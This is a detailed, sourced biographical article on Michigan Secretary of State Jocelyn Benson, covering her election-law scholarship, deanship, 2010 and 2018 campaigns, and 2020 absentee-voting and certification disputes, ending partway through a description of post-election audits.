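# Jocelyn Benson: Her Career from Election-Law Scholar to Michigan Secretary of State and Governor-Elect

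## What did Benson do as a civil-rights worker, law professor and dean?

Jocelyn Benson is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who has been Michigan's Secretary of State since January 2019. On 3 November 2026, Michigan voters elected her governor over the Republican John James, and she takes office on 1 January 2027. She studied the Secretary of State's job as a scholar before she held it. She joined a Detroit law faculty in 2005, taught election law there, and published a book in 2010 about the officials who oversee state elections. She lost her first race for Secretary of State the same year.

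In most states, the secretary of state is the chief elections officer, with duties that can include registering voters, enforcing election rules and certifying results. The job is separate from that of the federal secretary of state, who handles foreign policy. Michigan voters elect their secretary, who also heads a department that issues driver's licenses and identity cards and registers vehicles. Residents can register to vote when they visit its branch offices for other business, so a branch's location can affect who registers.

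More than 1,600 county, city and township clerks conduct Michigan's elections locally, and the Secretary does not run the polling places. The clerks also keep voters' applications for absentee ballots, as the Secretary's lawyers pointed out in a 2020 lawsuit that Kyritsis (2023) summarizes in *Public Interest Legal Foundation v. Benson*. The Bureau of Elections, a civil-service staff in the Secretary's department led by a director of elections, guides the clerks and checks petitions. A separate body, the Board of State Canvassers, certifies statewide results and rules on whether petitions qualify. The governor appoints its four members, two from each major party, with the Senate's consent, according to the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency. A motion therefore fails on a tie if the members split along party lines.

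### Training and first jobs

Benson grew up in Pittsburgh and graduated from Wellesley College in Massachusetts in 1999. According to a Harvard Law School profile, she moved to Alabama right afterward to investigate hate groups and hate crimes for the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights organization in Montgomery. While there, she visited the Edmund Pettus Bridge in Selma, where police beat voting-rights marchers in 1965. She also earned a master's degree at Oxford as a Marshall Scholar and worked at National Public Radio as a legal assistant to Nina Totenberg, its Supreme Court correspondent.

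Benson entered Harvard Law School intending to become a voting-rights lawyer. As a research assistant to the law professor Christopher Edley Jr., she worked for passage of the Help America Vote Act. The law, passed in 2002 after the disputed 2000 presidential election, set election standards and gave states money to meet them. From 2002 to 2004 she was also voting-rights policy coordinator at the Civil Rights Project, a research center then based at Harvard.

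Benson earned her law degree in 2004, and for that year's presidential election the Democratic National Committee hired her to build an election-protection program, a corps of trained people who help voters at risk of being turned away. Bailey (2009), in *Longtime Advocate of Fair Elections Jocelyn Benson Makes Bid*, calls it the first nationwide program of its kind. She writes that Benson recruited and trained coordinators in 21 states and that more than 17,000 election lawyers took part. Those numbers deserve some caution because Bailey was writing a friendly profile at the start of Benson's first campaign, and Benson, in a 2010 column quoted in the Michigan Republican Party's *Benson Called It A “War Over The Future Of Our Democracy”*, wrote of more than 17,000 "people", not lawyers. Wayne Law's *Jocelyn Benson*, a university biography, credits her with three later statewide efforts in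 Michigan that, unlike the 2004 program, were nonpartisan.

Benson moved to Detroit to clerk for Judge Damon Keith of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan. In 2005 she joined the law faculty of Wayne State University, also in Detroit.

### A petition drive and what she made of it

Her first big subject in Michigan was a petition drive that had begun in 2004. Michigan's constitution lets citizens put an amendment on the ballot if they collect signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last governor's race. A committee called the Michigan Civil Rights Initiative, part of a multistate campaign by the activist Ward Connerly, wanted to ban affirmative action in public universities, hiring and contracting. Its petition proposed to end discrimination and "preferential treatment" but did not include the words "affirmative action".

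*Election fraud and the initiative process* (Benson, 2007) begins with people who said that circulators had lied to them. Lawrence Fears, of Detroit, could not read the petition because padding and tape on the clipboard obscured it. He signed because the circulator told him it would keep affirmative action. Outside a post office, another circulator assured Ruthie Stevenson, president of the county NAACP, that Ruthie Stevenson supported the petition, which was false. Some circulators were themselves confused. The Reverend Nathaniel Smith's managers had told him the measure was pro-affirmative-action, and he gathered about 500 signatures before a voter corrected him.

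The committee needed 317,757 signatures and filed 508,202 in January 2005. The Secretary of State's staff checked a random sample of 500 and found 50 invalid. That rate left more than enough valid signatures, and state law did not require further checks. When opponents brought their fraud claims to the Board of State Canvassers that July, a motion to investigate failed on a 2–2 vote, and a motion to certify the petition also failed. The Michigan Court of Appeals then held that the Legislature had not given the Board authority to investigate what circulators tell people, and ordered the Board to approve the petition. The Michigan Civil Rights Commission (2006) did investigate, holding hearings in four cities and receiving more than 500 affidavits. It wrote to the state supreme court of "shameful acts of deception", but the justices declined to reopen the case.

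Opponents sued in federal court under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits voting practices that give racial minorities unequal access to the political process. After a two-day hearing in August 2006, Judge Arthur Tarnow accepted nearly all of their arguments in *Operation King's Dream, et al. v. Connerly, et al*, but ruled against them. He held that Section 2 covers petitions as well as ballots, and that a private committee can violate it. He found "systematic voter fraud" and blamed state institutions, including the Secretary of State and the Bureau of Elections, for "almost complete institutional indifference" to credible complaints. But he concluded that Section 2 offered no remedy because the committee had deceived white and minority voters alike, giving them "equal access to a deceptive political process".

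The number of signatures also weakened the plaintiffs' case. Christopher Thomas, the state's director of elections, testified that the petition would qualify even without the disputed signatures of Black voters. A rough calculation supports him. If 10% of the filing was invalid, as in the sample, about 457,000 valid signatures remained. Subtracting the 125,000 that the plaintiffs said circulators had obtained from minority voters by fraud leaves about 332,000, some 15,000 more than the law required. But nobody had established how many white signers the circulators had also misled, so it was not known whether the petition would have qualified on honestly obtained signatures alone.

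The measure passed that November by 58 to 42, according to the Center for Individual Rights, a legal group on the initiative's side. The appeal ended in August 2007, when the Sixth Circuit found the request to keep the measure off the ballot moot, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Operation King's Dream v. Connerly*. The Center for Individual Rights regarded the suit as an attack on free speech, since the petition "stated on its face exactly what it would do". William Allen, a political scientist who opposed affirmative action, gave testimony that supported this description. He told Tarnow that he had read the petition easily and that the circulator had not misrepresented it. His testimony suggests that a careful signer could find out what the measure would do, but it is a weaker answer to Fears, who tried to read the text and couldn't. Tarnow also noted that no official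 wording said "affirmative action" until the state wrote its own ballot summary in 2006.

In an abstract reprinted in Turtle Talk's *Benson on Election Fraud and Prop. 2* (2007), Benson started from the principle that campaigns owe signers truthfulness and clarity whatever the initiative contains, so her argument did not depend on the merits of affirmative action. She stressed that most of the voters who said they had been misled were African American, a group with a long history of barriers to voting. Her main complaint was that the claims had gone before state and federal authorities and none had acted on them.

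She announced three proposals for the states and one for Congress, and her introduction describes two of the state proposals. Under the first, officials reviewing a petition could draw an "inference" of fraud from the evidence, which would trigger a full investigation. Investigators might contact every signer directly or mail each one a postcard offering a chance to withdraw. Postcards are cheap, but they detect fraud only when signers reply. Fines on the offending campaign could cover the cost of the investigation. The second proposal would bar campaigns from paying circulators by the signature, because paying that way gives circulators a reason to lie. The company that ran the Michigan drive had paid its circulators this way. She noted that several federal appeals courts had accepted such bans where states adopted them in response to real evidence of fraud.

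Benson considered claims under the Voting Rights Act and the Fourteenth Amendment and concluded that Congress needed to write a new statute. Judge Tarnow's decision is the best evidence for her conclusion, because he found the fraud proved but had no law to apply to it.

Michigan never took up the pay ban, and Bridge Michigan reports that lawmakers have repeatedly failed to change the system. In 2022, a year of petition fraud in the state, the organizer of one petition drive was paying more than $15 a signature, according to WNYC's *The price of a ballot signature is way up*. Dickson (2026), in *Benson's Bureau Slow-Walked Citizen-Only Voting to Death*, quotes the description in Benson's 2007 article of an exhaustive review, in which officials would contact all signers, as a standard that her own bureau fails to meet. The article's introduction is less demanding than the quotation suggests.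 It says officials could either contact every signer or use the postcard, and only after they had inferred fraud.

### Fraud by voters, fraud against voters

Two years later, Benson (2009) developed a general argument from the Michigan episode in *Voter Fraud or Voter Defrauded*. She distinguished "voter-initiated" fraud, which voters commit themselves, from "voter-targeted" fraud, in which others deceive or intimidate them. She argued that federal judges deferred more readily to states fighting the first kind, even though the available evidence, which she called "only mildly conclusive", suggested that the second kind was more common and more harmful. She wanted courts to weigh a state's interest in fighting a type of fraud by considering how strong the evidence was that it happened and which constitutional rights were at stake, both in the fraud and in the state's measures against it.

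Her other main subject was the Voting Rights Act. In several pieces, she argued for better help for voters with limited English, and for extending that help to communities the act did not cover. Others dealt with preclearance, the requirement in Section 5 of the act that certain places get federal approval before changing any voting rule. Justice Anthony Kennedy had seen a "fundamental flaw" in Section 5, because a covered state might have to consider race in drawing districts to comply with it, but could violate the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause by doing so. In *A Shared Existence*, Benson (2010) answered that this conflict had faded because courts and Congress had narrowed how the Justice Department enforced Section 5, and the covered places had learned to comply with the Constitution on their own.

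### Buena Vista

Pluta (2013) explains in *SCOTUS decision lifts requirement for pre-clearing Michigan election laws* that preclearance applied to two Michigan townships, Buena Vista and Clyde, because of a record of inadequate help for Spanish-speaking voters. The Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency dates their coverage to the 1970s. Thomas told Pluta that the requirement reached "just about every Michigan election law" because statewide election laws also take effect in those townships.

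In 2007 the department of Secretary of State Terri Lynn Land, a Republican, sought to close its branch office in Buena Vista, Saginaw County. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Voting Determination Letter* (26 December 2007) shows how a preclearance decision worked.

The federal lawyers first needed a benchmark to decide whether closing the office changed a voting practice. Michigan wanted to use the date when the township came under Section 5. There had been no branch then, so closing one would change nothing. The department rejected this because, under the case law, the benchmark was the last change that federal officials had approved, and they had approved voter registration at a Buena Vista branch in 1993. The state had moved the office around 1999 without seeking approval, so the department ruled on the move first, let it stand, and used the office at its newer address as the benchmark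 for the closure.

Michigan had to prove that the closure had neither the purpose nor the effect of limiting the right to vote because of race. The closure would have that effect only if it left minority voters worse off than before.

The department thought they would be. Since 2002, Secretary of State branches had produced 79.13% of the township's voter registrations. Buena Vista was 55.6% Black and 9.6% Latino, and its branch was the county's only one in a majority-minority township. The next nearest branch was an 18-mile round trip away, at least an hour and 40 minutes by bus. Michigan was also about to start asking voters for photo identification at the polls, and it issued state identity cards only through these branches. The department objected to the closure but let the identification rule go ahead, partly because a voter without a card could sign an affidavit and vote normally. The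 objection meant the closure had no legal force unless the department withdrew it or a federal court in Washington approved the change.

Wayne Law says that Benson "successfully blocked" the closure, but the legal power to block it belonged to the Justice Department, whose letter refers to information from "other interested parties" without naming her. The Michigan House Democrats credit residents who "fought hard" for the office. Benson may well have supplied arguments or evidence that mattered, but the university's wording makes a shared effort sound like hers alone. Even after this victory, the branch remained a candidate for closure for nearly a decade. In 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the part of the act that decided which places needed preclearance, so Michigan no longer had to seek it.

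### Foreclosures and district maps

Before the 2008 election, rumors spread in Michigan that people would use foreclosure lists to challenge voters at the polls, on the theory that someone who had lost a house no longer lived at the registered address. Foreclosure is a poor test of residence because a family can stay in a house for months after the process begins. Benson testified before the U.S. House Judiciary Committee and called on Land to ban such challenges. According to Bailey, the dispute led Benson to run for Land's job in 2010.

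After losing that race, she returned to the university and to the Michigan Center for Election Law, a nonpartisan group she had founded. In 2011, as Michigan redrew its districts after the census, the center ran what Wayne Law calls the state's first "Citizens' Redistricting Competition", which gave residents software to draw their own maps. The Legislature drew the official maps and did not have to consider the entries. Benson published an article on the process that year, *How Serpentine Districts Became Law*. The official maps needed preclearance in Buena Vista and Clyde as well, and this time Michigan applied directly to the court in Washington. It filed in November 2011 and had won by the end of February, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Michigan v. United States*.

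### Dean of Wayne Law

Wayne State made Benson interim dean of its law school in December 2012. At the time, she was associate director of the school's Damon J. Keith Center for Civil Rights, named for the judge she had clerked for. She had created a project there to track hate incidents in Michigan and find legal support for victims. After a national search, the university made her permanent dean from 16 June 2014. She was the eleventh dean, and the second woman dean, since the school's founding in 1927.

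Benson was 36 when she was appointed permanent dean. She was born on 22 October 1977, so she was 35 when she became interim dean. Accounts that give her age as 36 in 2012 confuse the two appointments. Sources also differ on the record she is said to have set. Wayne Law, announcing the appointment, called her the youngest woman ever to lead a U.S. law school, and Harvard Law School says much the same. The university's later biography limits the comparison to accredited schools. Her official state biography, the Michigan Secretary of State's *Jocelyn Benson*, limits it further, to a "top-100, accredited" school. None of these sources gives the ages of other deans, and the narrowest claim is the most plausible.

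The provost, Margaret Winters, said in the announcement that Benson had already raised the school's *U.S. News & World Report* ranking and its bar-passage rate, the share of graduates who pass the licensing exam. Winters gave no figures for either. Eighteen months is a short time for a dean to affect exam results, since a law degree normally takes three years and the graduates taking the exam had enrolled before Benson took over. The new programs are more clearly her work. Under her, the school opened several legal clinics, where students practice law before they graduate, and started a master's degree in U.S. law for foreign lawyers.

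In 2015 the school set up the Levin Center in honor of former U.S. senator Carl Levin, and Benson directed it from the fall of 2016 until August 2017. She stepped down as dean in September 2016 to become chief executive of the Ross Initiative in Sports for Equality, a venture to improve race relations whose backers included the NFL, the NBA and ESPN. She ran the organization until 2018 and also advised its founder, the billionaire real-estate developer Stephen M. Ross, on his philanthropy.

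## What did her 2010 book argue, and why did her first campaign fail?

Benson was a student at Oxford in November 2000, when the presidential election came down to Florida. Katherine Harris, who was both Florida's secretary of state and co-chair of George W. Bush's campaign there, certified him as the state's winner. She had denied hand recounts in heavily Democratic counties, according to Florida Politics' *Katherine Harris weighs in on electing Florida's Secretary of State*. Bush's margin was 537 votes after court challenges that reached the U.S. Supreme Court.

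Until then, secretaries of state had worked in relative obscurity. The following April, Harris and four other secretaries spoke at the House Administration Committee's first hearing on election reform, as Pew Charitable Trusts reported in *Harris in spotlight as Congress debates election reform* (2001). In 2004 attention moved to Ohio, where Secretary of State Kenneth Blackwell also chaired Bush's re-election campaign in the state. Officials set provisional ballots aside until they can confirm the voter's eligibility, and Blackwell refused to count those submitted in the wrong precinct. A federal appeals court upheld his decision, and Bush carried Ohio by more than 118,000 votes.

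Secretaries of state disagreed about how far they should stay out of party politics. Pew Charitable Trusts (2007) reported that those in nine states had chosen not to endorse candidates or join campaign committees, while Indiana's Todd Rokita, a Republican, and Rhode Island's Ralph Mollis, a Democrat, had already endorsed candidates for president. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Secretaries of state flashpoint in 06* (2006) reports that 20 secretaries were running for office that year and that most of them kept their election duties, even though they were on the ballot.

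### A sympathetic book about the office

Benson's first long treatment of the subject was *Democracy and the Secretary* (Benson, 2008), a law-review article. Its subtitle refers to the "crucial role" of state election administrators in promoting both accuracy and access. The same year, on sabbatical from Wayne State, she met 30 of the 37 secretaries who then oversaw elections in their states. She turned the interviews into a 170-page book, *State Secretaries of State: Guardians of the Democratic Process* (Benson, 2010), which quotes from them at length.

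Seven of the eleven chapters each cover one part of the job. Benson describes the secretary as an advocate for voters, an educator, a reformer, a protector, an enforcer and a certifier of results, and devotes another chapter to making voting accessible. Two other chapters cover the secretary's relationship with the political parties and oversight by Congress. She placed short profiles of ten secretaries, five from each party, between the chapters. The profile of Ohio's Jennifer Brunner, the Democrat who succeeded Blackwell, follows the chapter on protecting voters, and Rokita's follows the one on enforcement.

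The publisher presented Benson's book as an answer to "overly critical coverage of election errors". Benson used the term "Katherine Harris effect" for the suspicion that many secretaries of state secretly manipulate elections to help their own party. The library magazine *Choice* summarized her reply as saying that secretaries are typically "honourable, creative, and innovative" people overshadowed by a few controversies. In 2018, Legal News' *Former law dean views candidacy as road to 'change'* described the book's purpose as illustrating "best practices" that other secretaries could adopt.

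Her choice of subjects fits that argument. Rokita had made a presidential endorsement, while Minnesota's Mark Ritchie and New Hampshire's Bill Gardner came from states whose secretaries declined to make any. Benson treated all three as people worth learning from. But interviews with officeholders are better evidence of how they understand their duty than of whether party loyalty affects their decisions, since a secretary who had tilted an election would be unlikely to have told her. Some of the book's early praise also came from people in it. Ritchie wrote the foreword, and Gardner, in a comment for the publisher, called it the most comprehensive study of its kind.

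The chapter on certification has the clearest pair of cases. In Florida, many counties recounted ballots by hand and sent in revised totals, some of which Harris rejected. In Washington State, election officials counted the votes for governor three times in 2004. Republican Dino Rossi led after the first two counts, but Democrat Christine Gregoire won the final hand count by 129 votes, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *'Election for the Ages' chronicles '04 gov's election*. Sam Reed, the secretary who oversaw the counts, was a Republican. His example is especially useful evidence for Benson's argument because it shows that a partisan official can preside over his own party's defeat.

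Ritchie was another model. He presided over the long recount of Minnesota's 2008 U.S. Senate race, which Democrat Al Franken won. His reform program included online voter registration, early voting and a uniform, centralized count of absentee ballots. He also wanted to narrow the margin that triggers an automatic recount at public expense. Benson later campaigned for online registration and early voting too.

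Benson also described the dispute over electronic voting machines after 2004, when critics asked whether someone could hack them and many people wanted a paper record that each voter could check. The Michigan Republican Party later quoted this passage under a heading accusing her of floating a hacking theory. The quoted words do not support that accusation, because in them she reports other people's allegations to explain why people wanted paper records.

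### What Chapin found missing

Doug Chapin, a specialist in election administration, reviewed the book favorably for the *Election Law Journal* after the 2010 election. Chapin (2011) called it a careful treatment rather than a partisan manifesto, and thought Benson had been so even-handed that her own views were "not at all apparent". He compared her method to that of the political scientist Richard Fenno, who followed members of Congress around their districts to learn how they saw their constituents.

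His main objection was that Benson had almost entirely overlooked the local officials who run elections. He found three paragraphs about them, ending with the observation that they work "either under the direction or influence" of state administrators. The table of contents supports his objection, since no chapter is about clerks. Local officials do appear in the book's cases, such as Harris's conflict in Florida, which was partly with counties that had sent her new totals. But a reader wouldn't learn from these cases what a secretary can order a clerk to do, or what happens when the clerk refuses. Dealing with clerks is a large part of the secretary's job in Michigan, where they conduct the voting.

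Chapin suspected that Benson had left the subject out on purpose because, as a candidate, she expected to work with those clerks and was running against one of them. The second reason is doubtful, since Ruth Johnson, the clerk of Oakland County, joined the race only in April 2010, and Benson may well have finished the manuscript by then. A simpler explanation is that Benson based the book on her interviews with secretaries of state.

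Chapin also thought the book was already dated. Federal money under the Help America Vote Act was running out, and local officials had begun to defy or ignore secretaries, who were again responsible for elections without the authority to enforce their decisions. The job was also not much of a route to higher office. Eleven sitting secretaries sought higher office in 2010, he wrote, and two succeeded: Rokita, who went to Congress, and Jay Dardenne, who became Louisiana's lieutenant governor. Two others in Benson's book, Brunner and Kentucky's Trey Grayson, lost their parties' nominations for the U.S. Senate.

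One election is weak evidence for this, particularly that one, because both winners were Republicans in a Republican year and the count partly reflects the secretaries' party. Chapin himself mentioned Jan Brewer, who had gone from secretary of state to governor of Arizona the year before, when the governor left for a federal post.

He cautioned that the office's decline might be temporary. Grayson, who had left the office by then, told an interviewer in a report carried by KCUR, a Kansas City public radio station, that its importance was "probably more bark than bite". Martin (2026), however, finds in *Unilateral Election Administration* that most states give one chief official "immense power", including unilateral authority over matters from voting equipment to certification. This legal authority does not settle Chapin's question about whether local officials will obey, but the office did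 not return to the anonymity he had thought possible.

### Running for the job

Benson began her campaign in 2009, and for nearly a year no other Democrat joined the race. Michigan's parties choose their nominees for Secretary of State at conventions, not in primaries, and the Democrats nominated her in 2010. Terri Lynn Land, the Republican incumbent, could not run again because of term limits.

Lansing City Pulse (2010) reported that Republican activists recruited Johnson because they doubted their existing candidates could beat Benson. Johnson ran although the Secretary's salary of $124,900 was lower than her own, and she defeated five rivals at the Republican convention. She had been a county commissioner and a state representative before spending six years as county clerk. Benson had studied election administration closely but had never run an election office.

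*Inside the Michigan 2010 election* (2010) published both nominees' written answers to questions from Michigan Township News, a magazine read by many of the local officials whom the winner would supervise. Benson wanted to allow early in-person voting and to let people vote absentee without giving one of the approved reasons Michigan then required. She proposed registering citizens automatically when they applied for a driver's license or state identity card, allowing online registration, and giving the state more oversight of groups that run registration drives. She also promised to be accessible to clerks, and wrote that the state should either pay for reforms that raised local costs or drop them.

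Much of her program had nothing to do with voting. She wanted to let drivers register vehicles for several years at a time and book appointments at branch offices, and to put service kiosks in grocery stores and banks. She also proposed an online page of shame for candidates who failed to file their campaign-finance reports.

Republicans argued that Benson's plans for same-day registration and wider voting by mail would invite fraud. This overstated her position on same-day registration, at least by October. She told the township magazine that she would support it only if identification rules were strict enough to prevent impersonation and clerks fully backed it. Johnson opposed it outright, citing a Milwaukee election in which, she said, a police official had found more than a thousand votes that nobody could attribute to qualified voters. Such a gap can come from fraud or bad record-keeping,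 and Johnson's answer did not establish which.

Benson and Johnson were closer on absentee voting than their argument about fraud suggests. As a legislator, Johnson had twice voted against removing the requirement to give a reason for voting absentee. By 2010 she was proposing to let people do so without a reason if they came to the clerk's office and showed identification. She objected to mailed ballots, which she said somebody could steal or a voter might fill in under pressure, but she would have kept postal voting for older people, those with disabilities and members of the military. The Legislature would have had to make either candidate's change.

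Johnson could also point to a scandal. That summer she uncovered evidence that a county Democratic official who had previously worked for Benson's campaign had signed an affidavit for bogus candidates. The sheriff's office opened an investigation. Lansing City Pulse reported no involvement by Benson.

### The pledge of nonpartisanship

While campaigning, Benson was harsher about Harris than she had been in her book. In a May 2010 column for the *Michigan Chronicle*, which the Michigan Republican Party reproduces, she wrote that Florida had shown how one secretary's independent decisions "could change the course of a presidential election". Her examples were removing eligible voters from the rolls and certifying a result before a full recount. "In 2004 we saw the same thing", she added, in Ohio. The comparison is weak because only 537 votes separated the candidates in Florida, so almost any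 ruling there might have mattered, while Blackwell's rulings in Ohio would have had to affect more than 118,000 votes.

She drew a rule of conduct from this history. According to Dickson (2026), in *Trump's 2016 Win Turned Jocelyn Benson Hyperpartisan*, she promised during the campaign to take an "oath of nonpartisanship" if she won. He quotes her writing that "if elected I will not co-chair any campaigns or endorse any candidates" in elections whose results she would certify. Dickson, who writes for the Michigan Enjoyer, is a hostile critic and does not say where the pledge appeared. The quotation is still probably genuine, because it goes on to describe a suspicion that secretaries "nefariously work behind the scenes" for their party, in nearly the same words as the passage on Harris in Benson's book.

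Dickson complains that Benson never took the oath after winning the office in 2018, and that she endorsed Kamala Harris for president in 2024. Strictly, Benson had made the promise for a term she did not win. But her reason was that a campaign role like Katherine Harris's destroys voters' trust, which applies to any secretary in any year. The wording also left a large gap because it did not cover a secretary who is herself a candidate. Benson addressed that problem in 2026 by adopting the rules described in the Michigan Department of State's *Secretary Benson releases firewall policy for 2026 election administration* (2026).

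### The defeat

WKAR's *Johnson, Benson look to boost vote in SOS race* (2010) reports that Benson made nine stops across the state on the last day of the campaign. She lost the next day, 2 November 2010, with 1,434,796 votes (45.2%) to Johnson's 1,608,270 (50.7%). Three minor-party candidates shared the remaining 4%, too few votes to change the outcome even if all of them had gone to Benson.

Democratic losses nationwide are the best-supported explanation for Benson's defeat. Of the 26 secretary of state's offices on the ballot that year, Democrats had held 15 and kept only 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Secretary of State elections, 2010*. The losers included Michael Mauro of Iowa, one of the incumbents Benson had profiled. Mauro and Benson both had the support of the Secretary of State Project, a political group founded in 2006 to elect Democrats to these offices in closely divided states.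 Nine of its eleven candidates had won before 2010, but five of the seven it endorsed that year lost, according to Kastner's *George Soros and SOS Project hit hard on Election Day* (2010). Its support for Benson amounted to only $3,250.

There is less evidence that the arguments about fraud or experience decided the race. A September poll reported in Lanthorn's *Secretary of State* (2010), a student newspaper article, had Johnson ahead by 31% to 25%, with the rest undecided. She won by about five and a half points, so the undecided voters must have split almost evenly between the two women, and the last weeks of campaigning seem to have changed little. Johnson's experience may have helped her build the early lead, as the activists who recruited her had hoped, but a less experienced Republican might also have won in 2010.

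## How did she win the office, and what did she do in her first term?

Term limits barred Secretary of State Ruth Johnson from running again in 2018, and Benson announced her second campaign for the office in October 2017. By then she had led a law school and a nonprofit, and she argued in WHMI's *Former Law School Dean Seeks Second Run At Sec. Of State* (2017) that those jobs were similar to the Secretary of State's.

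Her main promise was a "30-minute guarantee" that nobody would need more than half an hour to get in and out of a branch office or a polling place. According to The Mining Journal's *Secretary of state candidate visits Marquette, talks about goals* (2018), she planned to train branch employees, move services online and set up separate offices for different kinds of business. These changes all applied to the branches, and she had much less power over waits at polling places, which clerks run.

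Her Republican opponent, Mary Treder Lang, had a background in cybersecurity and sat on the board of Eastern Michigan University. Treder Lang also wanted shorter waits, and she proposed requiring a branch visit only once every eight years, for a new license photo, according to The State News (2018). In August 2018, Benson offered county clerks a five-point election security plan. It included routine statistical audits after elections, standard training for poll workers and a commission of security experts, according to The Mining Journal's *Democratic nominee Benson outlines election security plan* (2018).

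Benson won on 6 November 2018 with 2,213,243 votes (52.9%) to Treder Lang's 1,840,118 (44.0%), according to the state's official count. No Democrat had won the office since 1990. Democrats also won the races for governor and attorney general, and the party's wider success helped her much as its losses had hurt her in 2010. Judge Keith, for whom she had clerked, swore her in on 1 January 2019.

### The amendment she had to carry out

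Voters approved Proposal 3, an amendment to the state constitution that Benson had supported, on the same day they elected her. Until then, a Michigan voter needed an approved reason to vote absentee, such as being 60 or older, having a disability, expecting to be out of town, or being in jail awaiting trial. The amendment let every registered voter vote absentee without a reason during the 40 days before an election. It also let people register at the clerk's office through Election Day. Unless they declined, the state had to register eligible citizens automatically when they did business at a Secretary of State branch office.

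In 2010, Benson had campaigned for automatic voter registration and no-reason absentee voting, and the amendment established both without action by the Legislature. It also required officials and judges to interpret these rights liberally in favor of voters, and that clause became important in court two years later.

The clerks would do most of the new work, but the department had to build the systems. By July 2020, the department had set up automatic and online registration and an online application for absentee ballots, according to the Michigan Department of State's *Benson implementing voter-approved elections improvements during pandemic* (2020). It had also redesigned ballot envelopes to meet postal standards, supplied drop boxes, recruited more than 5,000 election workers and joined a multistate system for keeping voter lists accurate.

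Some of the changes Benson wanted still needed legislation. She asked lawmakers to let clerks start processing absentee ballots before Election Day, to count ballots that arrived up to two days late if voters had mailed them in time, and to make clerks contact voters whose signatures did not match. She complained that the Republican-controlled Legislature had passed one election bill in 19 months.

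A second amendment in 2018 moved redistricting from the Legislature to a commission of citizens. Benson's office had to send applications to at least 10,000 randomly chosen voters, and it sent 250,000, according to Bridge Michigan. The commission's maps became law, unlike the entries in her 2011 map-drawing competition.

### Applications for 7.7 million voters

The presidential primary in March 2020 was the first major election under the new absentee rules, and the coronavirus reached Michigan the same month. On 23 March Benson announced that her office would mail an absentee ballot application to every voter with a local election on 5 May. Nearly a quarter of eligible voters took part, about twice the usual share, and 99% of them returned their ballots by mail or drop box.

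On 19 May she extended the plan to the whole state, so that all 7.7 million registered voters would receive an application to vote by mail in the August primary and the November general election. About 1.3 million voters on permanent lists received applications from their clerks, and some clerks were already mailing them to everyone in their area. The Bureau of Elections mailed applications to the rest, according to the Michigan Department of State's *Benson: All voters receiving applications to vote by mail*. The Associated Press (2020) put the cost at $4.5 million in federal coronavirus relief, and Bridge Michigan later put it at $4.2 million.

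Johnson, by then a state senator, objected that clerks had always handled these requests, and accused Benson, her successor, of "taking unilateral actions with no input and questionable motives". Julie Calley, a Republican state representative, thought the money would have done more good if spent on protective equipment and faster counting machines. Benson's department did set aside millions of federal dollars for protective equipment, tabulators, envelope openers and drop boxes, but the mailing used money that could have bought more.

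On 20 May President Trump mistakenly tweeted that Michigan was sending absentee ballots, rather than applications, to 7.7 million people, "illegally and without authorization by a rogue Secretary of State", and threatened to hold up federal money. Benson corrected him within about an hour, according to *Trump's False Tweet About Michigan Absentee Ballot Applications* (2020). The Mining Journal's *Trump threatens funds for states easing voting in pandemic* (2020) reports that he changed "ballots" to "applications" about six hours later but repeated the threat. Republican secretaries of state had mailed applications in other states. An application does not let anyone vote until a clerk has matched its signature to the voter's record. Still, Michigan's voter list was out of date in places, and people complained that applications arrived at wrong addresses or in the names of voters who had died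 long before.

Three plaintiffs sued, arguing that Benson had no authority to send the forms. On 25 August, she won in the Court of Claims, which hears cases against the state. One plaintiff, Robert Davis, appealed, and the Court of Appeals ruled for Benson 2 to 1 on 16 September.

Michigan's absentee voting statute lists three ways to apply for a ballot: a signed request, a form from the city or township clerk, or a federal postcard. It does not mention the Secretary, and the judges disagreed about whether she could still distribute applications. Judge Patrick Meter (2020), dissenting on this point, thought the plain text barred her from doing so. Writing for the majority in *Robert Davis v Secretary of State*, Redford (2020) found nothing in the statute that limited her general powers as chief elections officer. He added that some voters would not have known about their new right, and that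 telling them about it fitted the amendment's instruction to read voting rights liberally.

Davis had a precedent in a 2007 ruling by the same court against Detroit's city clerk, who had mailed unsolicited applications to about 150,000 of the city's 500,000 voters while she was a candidate herself. Redford distinguished the case partly because Benson was not on the ballot in 2020 and had not selected a subset of voters. That reasoning would have made a mailing harder to defend in 2022, when she was running for re-election. She did not send one that year, but her stated reasons were that the pandemic had eased and many clerks were already mailing applications.

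For the November 2020 election, she followed the applications with a cheaper mailing. She sent 4.4 million voters postcards explaining how to apply online or through their clerk, at 32 cents each, according to the Michigan Department of State's *Benson to mail postcards encouraging voters to apply online*. The department gave local governments another $5.5 million for return postage, new envelopes, drop boxes and counting machines.

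### The count and the Board's vote

Eggert and Cassidy (2021) report in *AP Interview* that Michigan voters cast 3.2 million absentee ballots in November 2020, up from 1.2 million in the 2016 presidential election. It is hard to say how much of the increase Benson's mailings caused, because voters also had a new right to vote absentee and a reason to avoid polling places during the pandemic. Either would have produced a large rise without the mailings. Total turnout reached a record 5.5 million.

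Democrats voted absentee far more often than Republicans, in part because Trump had criticized the practice. Absentee ballots take longer to process, so early results came mostly from in-person voting and showed Republicans ahead. That lead disappeared as clerks reported the absentee totals. Trump and his allies sued to stop the count and later to overturn the result.

The Board of State Canvassers, on which Benson has no vote, had to decide whether to certify the results. National and state Republican leaders asked it to wait, and some people wanted an audit first. When the Board met on 23 November, Aaron Van Langevelde, one of its two Republicans, said it had no legal authority to delay. "We can't create the necessity out of thin air," he said, according to The State News (2020). He joined the two Democrats in voting to certify, and the other Republican, Norman Shinkle, abstained. Certification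 that day depended on Van Langevelde because the Board cannot act without a vote from each party. Michigan Public's *Michigan certifies Nov. 3 election results in 3-0 vote* (2020) gives Joe Biden's margin as more than 154,000 votes.

The campaign against the result continued after certification. One evening in early December, protesters gathered outside Benson's home in Detroit and chanted "Stop the steal." Benson told Harvard Law School that she and her four-year-old son were putting up Christmas decorations at the time. Some protesters reportedly carried guns. The police made no arrests.

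### What the audits checked

State law allows audits only after certification, and they cannot change a certified result. Benson's department counted more than 250 of them after the 2020 election. They were of three kinds:

- In a statewide risk-limiting audit, officials drew a random sample of paper ballots and compared the votes for president on them with the reported outcome. If the machines had named the wrong winner, a large enough sample would probably reveal it.
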